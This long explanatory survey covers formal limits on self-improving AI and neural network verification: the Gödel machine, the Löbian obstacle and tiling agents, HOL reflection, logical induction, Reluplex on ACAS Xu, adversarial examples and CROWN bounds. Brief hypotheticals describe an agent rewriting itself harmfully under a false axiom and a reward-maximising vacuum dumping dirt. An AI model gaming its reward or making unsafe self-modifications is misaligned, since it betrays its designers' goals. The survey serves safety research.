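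*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always reaches a decision can judge every proposed change correctly. The proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. A Gödel machine with true axioms avoids bad changes but misses some good ones. The theorem does not show how many it would miss in practice, and Schmidhuber had already argued that results of this kind matter little to a machine that faces a limited number of events.

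Proof-carrying code offers a better solution because the supplier can change the program to make it easier to prove safe. If nobody can prove that a sorting routine stays within its list, the supplier can add a check before each access. This makes the routine slightly slower but the proof simple.

Both schemes also depend on true assumptions. The kernel calls the code itself, so it can ensure that the precondition holds, and the main remaining risk is that its model of the processor is wrong. The designer of a Gödel machine has to supply true axioms about the outside world. With a false axiom, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and that rewrite could delete the software that might have exposed the mistake. If an observation contradicted an axiom, the machine could prove anything, including that every rewrite is an improvement.

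Schmidhuber's answer was to use probabilities. An axiom that gives an event a 99% chance does not lead to a contradiction when the event fails to happen. This avoids many contradictions, but the axioms must still allow for the probabilities that govern the environment.

Finally, a proof covers only what the policy or the utility function includes. In a textbook chapter also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy controls how the program uses memory but accepts any integer as the result, so a program that gets the sum wrong would pass. The host can add requirements if someone thinks of them and can express them formally.

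For a Gödel machine, the equivalent problem is a badly chosen utility function. Asked whether the machine might replace its utility function with a "bogus" one that promised enormous rewards, Schmidhuber replied that it could do so only if the replacement were provably useful according to the current function. This rule protects the original goal, including any mistakes in it. If the robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook were a Gödel machine, it would start dumping dirt as soon as it proved that doing so would increase its reward.

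## Löb's theorem and agents that must trust their successors, 2013 to 2026

A Gödel machine may replace the software that finds and checks its proofs if it can first prove that the replacement is worthwhile. But the replacement will also act on proofs, including ones that nobody has found yet, and the machine needs a reason to rely on them. The obvious reason is that whatever its proof system proves is true. In a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and Marcello Herreshoff argued that Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents the machine from using that reason. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent builds successors that share its design and build more of the same kind, like a pattern of identical tiles.

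### The argument the agent cannot make

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is safe, in a formal system T that contains at least ordinary arithmetic. Safe(b) means "action b is safe", and Prov(P) means "T proves P". A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded as a number. This makes Prov(P) a statement of arithmetic, which can itself appear in T's proofs.

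The agent now wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Building it is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that doing so is safe. The natural argument is:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The first step is a claim about the successor's program, and ordinary program verification can handle it. For the second, T has to prove Prov(Safe(b)) → Safe(b) for every action b, including actions nobody has thought of. Anyone who trusts T will find this obvious. But Martin Löb proved the following:

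If T proves Prov(P) → P, then T proves P.

So if T proved the second step for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe. The rule would then permit every action, and T would have proved a falsehood if any action is unsafe.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves Prov(P) → P, and reason as follows:

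1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent statement, "if T proves L, then P".
2. T also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof line by line.
3. From these two results, T proves P.
4. Since Prov(P) → P, it follows that P.

These four steps can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then P". This sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first three steps, T then proves P.

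Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, so it differs from the 2026 result that no automatic test can judge every proposed change correctly.

### Successors that nobody can predict

The agent could avoid the second step by checking every proof itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagined a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine cannot conclude that the statement is true, even if it knows that the assistant never makes a mistake. It has to fetch the proof and check every line. Proof-carrying code works the same way. With an assistant, checking only takes time, although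 some proofs may be too long to check. The method fails for a successor that has replaced the original agent, because the original is no longer there to check its proofs.

An agent that could work out in advance everything its successor will do, and prove each action safe, would already be as good as the successor at choosing actions. Similarly, someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. It is much easier to predict that the champion will win, and an agent has to trust a smarter successor for a similarly general reason. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem, which they called Vingean reflection after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport state the Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent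 that cannot predict what its successor will do.

### Weaker successors and endless ladders

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, and so on down to T₀. After ten handovers the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor. The designer therefore has to choose the maximum number of rewrites at the start, and every successor reasons in a weaker logic than its predecessor.

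Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver thought the constructions were clever but said they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he considered probably unavoidable.

His own approach adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The system can infer from any statement A that A is assertible, and it can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem because the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible".

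To make this useful, Weaver added a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. If the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can infer that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. A simpler rule, under which "A is provable" also permits the action, would be enough for this case. But Weaver's rule also works when the machine has proved only "either A is true or A is provable", which ought to permit the action but would not under the simpler rule.

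But the designer has to trust the rule for reasons the machine cannot prove. Weaver proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never declares a false arithmetical statement assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough. Adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic does not produce a contradiction, but in Weaver's system it makes "0 = 1" assertible, and the rule would then permit every action. For statements about assertibility, Weaver also had to give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

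All this applies to an assistant that only proves things. For a successor that acts, Weaver let each agent act on the conclusion that its goal is assertibly assertible, and so on, with assertibility repeated κ₁ times for the first agent, κ₂ times for the second, and so on. The axioms require κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to keep falling without ever reaching zero. But a proof can use only finitely many of the equations, and any finite number of them has a solution if κ₁ is large enough, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them. The agents can therefore hand over indefinitely, but only by reasoning about values of κ that cannot be ordinary numbers. Weaver also suggested simpler remedies, such as letting the second agent think but not act, or forbidding the machine to rewrite certain parts of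 its program.

### Self-replacement in a proof assistant

These ideas came closest to working software in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* implemented a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P". It built on earlier work in which Kumar and others represented a copy of the logic, inner HOL, inside the logic itself, outer HOL, and proved HOL's rules of inference sound. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code to prove that a given statement means the same in both. If the statement is provable in inner HOL, its truth then follows in outer HOL.

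Löb's theorem implies that outer HOL must assume something that inner HOL does not. The assumption here is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by combining them or by collecting all their subsets. If standard set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

One assumption of this kind justifies one handover. To justify many, Fallenstein and Kumar used a technique called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the mechanism that approves replacements. Before it installs a new version v, it demands a proof of this statement:

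For every number t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v and its successors behave safely for t updates.

Suppose the designer wants a guarantee for five updates and assumes five nested cardinals. Installing v uses one update, so v has to be safe for four more. The reflection principle uses one cardinal to conclude that the statement proved about v is true. This leaves four cardinals, which is what the statement requires for four updates. Each later update also uses one cardinal, so the five cardinals last for all five updates. Unlike on the ladder, every version uses the same logic and requires the same kind of proof, because the statement covers every t.

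A guarantee that covers any number of updates requires the designer to assume that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. This follows if there is a single Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often study. The assumption is strong, but an engineer would have far more reason to worry about the hardware or the definition of "safe" than about a contradiction in this part of set theory.

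Fallenstein and Kumar compared their method with Milawa, a theorem prover that already lets users replace its entire proof checker. A user must first prove, with the old checker, that the old checker could also have proved anything the new one accepts. This avoids Löb's theorem because the user doesn't have to prove that the old checker is sound. The new checker can be faster but cannot prove anything new. A version of HOL based on reflection could require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would allow stronger replacements.

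Kumar and Fallenstein did not verify an actual self-replacing system, and the operating system was only an illustration. Kumar's grant from the Future of Life Institute was for the next step, the toy agents. The two wanted to build them partly because the existing solutions were pen-and-paper proofs and theorem provers offered little support for self-reference. In December 2015, MIRI's *New paper* reported that the HOL work had run into difficulties that the theory had not revealed, mostly because of how HOL handles statements about unspecified types. By then the reasoning tool existed, and MIRI named toy agents that use it as the next goal.

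### Giving up introspection or certainty

The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that when T proves a statement, T can also prove that the statement is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief without the corresponding principle, positive introspection. An agent in these logics can know, without contradiction, that whatever it knows is true, but it may know something without knowing that it knows it. Ahrenbach argues that this suits people and other reasoners with imperfect information. The approach doesn't help an agent that acts on formal proofs, because any system that contains arithmetic can check its own finite proofs, and the designer cannot remove that ability.

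Another option is to replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm adjusts the prices so that no simple trading program can exploit mistakes in them to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

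This gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. The probability it assigns to a statement, on the condition that a later stage of the algorithm will put it above 90%, is at least about 90%. If it were regularly lower, a trader could buy under that condition and sell later at the higher price. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. The trust is also in later stages of the same algorithm, which is easier than trusting a redesigned program. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

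Demski and colleagues asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change itself, and no longer required a proof that each action is safe. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

Their first theorem, that an agent never gains an advantage by rewiring itself, follows almost immediately from the assumption that results depend only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. A robot that rewires itself to always press a green button does exactly as well as one that always presses it without rewiring. But the agent in the theorem chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation, so it never faces the original problem of trusting a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

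They therefore studied an agent that decides about one situation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it does better to press red this time too, even though it would gain from rewriting itself to press green both times. They exclude such cases by assumption and prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

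The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. In addition, it assumes that the agent does not underestimate the value of its best later choice, even though it does not know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. An agent with no strict preference might still modify itself, and the theorem applies equally to agents with harmful goals.

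*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about later choices by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The follow-up assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, whereas the earlier work treated self-modification as a separate class of action that always succeeds. On its page *Abram Demski*, the research training programme MATS says he is now asking when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific progress and the other representing progress by AI.

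### Whether anyone needs to solve it first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people had to solve this problem before they built advanced AI. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, he accepted that an agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning. But he argued that if people build an AI that is about as capable as they are and does what they want, it will also want its successors to do what they want. The AI should be at least as good as its designers at working out how to build such successors, so the designers can leave the problem to it. He also thought it would be surprising if an AI could understand why a new design was powerful but not why its own design pursued the right goals.

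One reply was that AI systems may have very uneven abilities. A system that excels at mathematics and programming could start redesigning itself long before it could judge the risks well, and its changes might come too fast for people to help.

Researchers at MIRI also argued that a long series of rewrites demands far more confidence than ordinary reasoning can provide. An agent that makes a billion changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, should expect about a thousand failures. To keep the total risk to about 1%, the risk of each change would have to be about one in 100 billion. The researchers knew of no way to reach that level without formal proof, and an agent that relies on proofs about future provers faces the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

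This arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no later version will notice and repair an earlier mistake. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano from the MIRI side of the debate, moves a long way towards his position. It suggests building an AI with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy and letting it make perhaps tens of significant improvements, each of which would need far less certainty than if there were a billion. The AI would then invent a decision-making framework reliable enough for rapid self-improvement.

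Other critics found the argument too abstract. They argued that people reason fairly reliably about their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that program verifiers succeed because programmers write code that is easy to verify. An AI could likewise restrict itself to changes that are easy to prove safe. MIRI's defenders replied that this works for a program whose behaviour one can analyse directly, such as a loop that counts down to zero. They said it works less well for a program that will learn about the world and design further programs, because the proof has to show that the successor will reason correctly about its own successors.

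Designers can avoid the Löbian obstacle more easily if they keep one part of the system fixed. In the simplest version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, every update must either leave the proof checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged or remove the mechanism. People then have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its logic proves only true statements. The obstacle becomes pressing only if the system must also be free to redesign the checker, and nobody has shown that a useful AI would need this freedom early on. One participant in the 2013 discussion *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* admitted that whoever builds advanced AI might solve the problem as a side effect of other work, but defended studying it because precisely stated difficulties are rare and research has to start somewhere.

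## The first exact verifiers for neural networks, 2010 to 2017

A trained neural network is easier to prove things about than a self-modifying agent, which has to trust programs that nobody has written yet. The network's parameters stop changing when training ends, and anyone who has them can write down exactly what it computes. To verify a network f, one chooses a set X of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then either proves that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X or finds a counterexample, an input in X for which it does not. X is usually infinite, so nobody can test every input. An exact verifier is sound and complete for such questions.

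### A robot arm and three hidden units

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, verified a network that predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of the robot's six joints. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited this work in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Pulina and Tacchella believed nobody had formally verified a learned function of this type before, but according to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Zakrzewski was the first to propose a verification method for networks with one hidden layer.

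The robot network had three hidden units and 25 parameters, and its typical error was 2.4 centimetres. Its 141 training examples all had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that its predictions would never leave that range.

Each hidden unit applies the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that solvers cannot handle exactly in general. The tool therefore covers the curve with boxes of width p and lets a unit return any value inside the relevant box. The real curve lies within the boxes, so if a solver proves that the boxed network's output stays in range, the real network's does too. If the solver finds a violation, the tool runs the real network on the input that caused it. If the real output is in range, the boxes were too coarse, so the tool narrows them and tries again.

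In about six seconds, the tool proved that the predictions always stay within 0.575 metres of the centre. It also found an input that takes them beyond 0.55 metres. The proved range was 64% wider than the desired range, even though the network's average error was small. Starting with very narrow boxes was impractical because the solver took 0.13 seconds to answer one easy question with p = 0.5 but about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

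Lindsey Kuper, a researcher at Intel, raised several objections in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). The network was tiny, and ordinary geometry gives the position of the hand without any learning. The most serious objection is that an engineer who needs outputs within a range can cut off any value that falls outside it, so the proof was of little practical use even for this network.

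### Adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers in 2013 pointed to a more useful property to verify, that small changes to an input don't change the label a network gives it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a particular wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the changes were hard to see. One well-known network labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Many of the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, also fooled networks trained on different data.

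Random testing is bad at finding such inputs. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by their search, reduced the accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this happens because networks behave too much like linear functions. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, changing every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 in each input, the sum rises by 7, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

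They used this idea to construct adversarial examples quickly and then trained a network on them. The trained network misclassified 17.9% of such examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. These figures cover only one method of attack, and a better attack might still succeed. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) cites work by Carlini and Wagner, who found that existing defences lacked thorough evaluation and often failed even to detect adversarial examples.

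Only a proof can show that no adversarial example exists near a given input. A network is locally robust at x, for a distance δ, if its answer stays the same when each value in x changes by at most δ. Proving this is a case of the general verification problem in which X is the set of all inputs within that distance. The property can be stated with one picture and a distance, without a formal definition of "pedestrian", but the theorem covers only pictures close to the chosen one.

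### Up to 2ⁿ cases

By 2017 many networks used ReLU units, which are easier to analyse exactly than logistic ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrated this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

b₁ = x and b₂ = −x

f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

y = f₁ + f₂

Here b is a unit's value before the ReLU function and f its value afterwards. A unit is active if b is positive, in which case f = b, and inactive if b is negative, in which case f = 0. When x is positive, only the first unit is active and y = x. When x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. The graph of the network therefore consists of two straight lines. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always equal to the input, but their equations make this true only when x is not negative.)

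Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. Once we know which units are active, the network is a single linear function, and standard algorithms can quickly check a linear condition on its output. The input set X may determine whether some units are active, for example by keeping b between 0.2 and 3. The difficulty is that n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

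Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. They proved this hardness by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list, such as "p or q or not r", is true.

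The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not r" as 1 − r. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. Anyone who can tell whether the output can reach that number can therefore solve the logical problem.

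Each input must also be exactly 0 or 1. The condition that Katz and colleagues printed to ensure this mistakenly allows x = 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero, with x from 0 to 1, corrects the error because only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in the worst case, but SAT solvers often handle large practical formulas.

### Repairing first and splitting later

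Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method starts with all variables at zero, then corrects those outside their limits one at a time, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If no adjustment can bring a variable within its limits, the system has no solution.

The simplex method cannot handle the condition f = ReLU(b) because that condition is not linear. Reluplex treats b and f as separate variables, lets them break the condition at first, and repairs them later. It verifies a property by searching for an input that violates it.

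Katz and colleagues asked whether their small network could produce an output between 0.5 and 1 from an input between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified form, the search goes like this:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Condition still broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
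| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The input 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without considering separately whether each unit is active.

Some questions do require splitting into cases. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never reaches 1.5. Each of f₁ and f₂ can be as high as 1, so adding their limits shows only that y is at most 2. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so f₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, f₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Therefore y never reaches 1.5.

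Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times, a number Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, which can settle other units without splitting. The team often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the limits settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

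They proved that the method is sound and complete, though their program used rounded arithmetic and so did not fully inherit the guarantee.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers, including two of the Reluplex team, had trained neural networks of less than three megabytes to replace the table. Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out errors between the tested points.

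There were 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft would no longer be safely separated in height. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each had about 13,000 parameters, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The five inputs to each network were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scored five advisories, and the system chose the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

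The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
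| 4. The same holds if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. If the aircraft are well separated in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. If they are well separated in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
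| 9. If the other aircraft is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. In another region far from the other aircraft, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Of the 171 questions, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left five unfinished. The finished ones took about ten days of running time. (In the 2025 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 such questions.) Reluplex nested at most 69 splits on a network with 300 units, so it avoided nearly all of the possible cases.

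The 35 refutations of property 2 exposed an error in the specification rather than in the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

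The exact specifications are also much narrower than the descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost head-on, each at more than 950 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they are less than a second from colliding, and a turn of three degrees per second can hardly help. The proof rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the network prevents collisions.

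The team also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, they proved that the advice stays the same within δ = 0.1, the largest distance they tried. At another, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds but proved there was none within 0.025. Larger regions could take far longer. At one input, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The team also tried to prove robustness for all inputs, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but managed this only for small networks.

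### Other methods of the time

General-purpose solvers did much worse on these networks. Katz and colleagues gave several of them eight simpler questions, with a limit of four hours for each. Two SMT solvers answered none, and two others answered two each. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with a mixed-integer encoding, which uses a 0-or-1 variable for each unit to record whether it is active. Gurobi answered three questions in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. All eight questions had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the programs could prove that no solution exists.

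Rüdiger Ehlers's verifier Planet, also from 2017, combined a SAT solver with linear approximations of the ReLU units. Other researchers simplified the problem, either by considering regions so small that no unit changes state or by checking a finite grid of points. A grid can miss a counterexample between two points, whereas Reluplex covers the whole region. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

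### Proofs about the finished network

One hope in the 2015 research priorities was high confidence that an agent "will learn to satisfy its design criteria". Reluplex does not provide this, because it checks a network only after training. It therefore needs no assumptions about the training data or the learning algorithm. Its proofs cover every input in a region, which is a much stronger guarantee than a PAC bound on average error.

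Reluplex accepts or rejects the result of an unverified procedure, as CompCert's checker for register allocation does. But CompCert's checker is small and verified, while Reluplex is a complicated program that can run for hours. If a network fails the check, the engineer gets a counterexample but no assurance that more training will fix the problem.

Retraining also changes the parameters, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply. When Pulina and Tacchella added the inputs that had misled their solver to the training data, with correct answers from a simulator, they eventually reduced the proved range from 0.575 to 0.355 metres. But in other cases, after adding a single example and retraining, they could no longer confirm limits they had proved before. An agent that keeps learning while in use would need a new proof after every change.

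ACAS Xu was also an unusually convenient subject because its five inputs have clear physical meanings and engineers could compare its answers with the original table. But the proofs cover only the advice, not the movement of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of the ACAS X table by Platzer and others, who had identified regions where collisions cannot occur. The combination might show that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

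## Faster neural network verifiers and the annual competitions, 2018 to 2026

Reluplex took hours to check some properties of a network with 300 units. From 2018, researchers built faster verifiers that start with a rougher calculation called bound propagation. This calculation goes through the network layer by layer to find limits that its outputs cannot exceed for any input in a given set. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property being checked. If not, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

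### A small proof in full

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that h(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. A graph of h shows this, because h is 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. But nobody can graph a function with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to prove the bound by calculation.

Interval bounds, the simplest method, track only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. These intervals show only that the difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is not enough for the proof. The bound is loose because the method does not account for both units receiving the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only when x = 1, where the second unit is 0.5.

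Linear bounds keep x in the calculation. Huan Zhang and colleagues published a method of this kind, CROWN, in 2018. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If a unit's value z before the ReLU function can be anywhere from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. For the first unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second unit, so an upper bound on h needs that unit's lower line, α(x − 0.5). This gives:

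h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5α + (0.5 − α)x

A linear function is largest at one end of its range, so h is at most 0.5 + 0.5α + |0.5 − α|.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as far from zero as l, and to 0 otherwise. Here this fixed rule gives α = 0 and a bound of 1, no better than intervals. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Kaidi Xu and colleagues instead adjusted the slopes to tighten the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the bound is 1 − 0.5α when α is below 0.5 and 1.5α when it is above, so the best choice is α = 0.5, with a bound of 0.75. A large network has a slope for every undecided unit, and the program improves them all together by gradient steps, much as in training. Any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and still be sound.

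But 0.75 is still more than 0.6, so the verifier has to split. It does so at x = 0, where the first unit switches on:

- If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and h(x) = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x. Setting α = 1 for the second unit gives h(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The verifier did not have to determine whether the second unit is active when x is positive. A verifier that used only interval bounds and repeatedly halved the range would have had to divide it into ten pieces.

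### Splitting inside a deep network

In this example, splitting on a unit only shortens the range of x. Deeper in a network, a unit's value z depends on all the inputs in a complicated way, so the assumption z ≥ 0 no longer corresponds to a simple range of inputs. A verifier could solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for every case, but this is slow.

In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Shiqi Wang and colleagues built the assumption into the bound itself. Suppose the output is at most 0.5 − 0.3z in the case z ≥ 0, and z could be as low as −1 if we ignored the assumption. The bound would then be 0.8. But when z ≥ 0, adding βz cannot lower the bound for any β ≥ 0, so 0.5 − 0.3z + βz is also valid. With β = 0.3, z cancels out and the bound falls to 0.5. The program adjusts every β together with the slopes.

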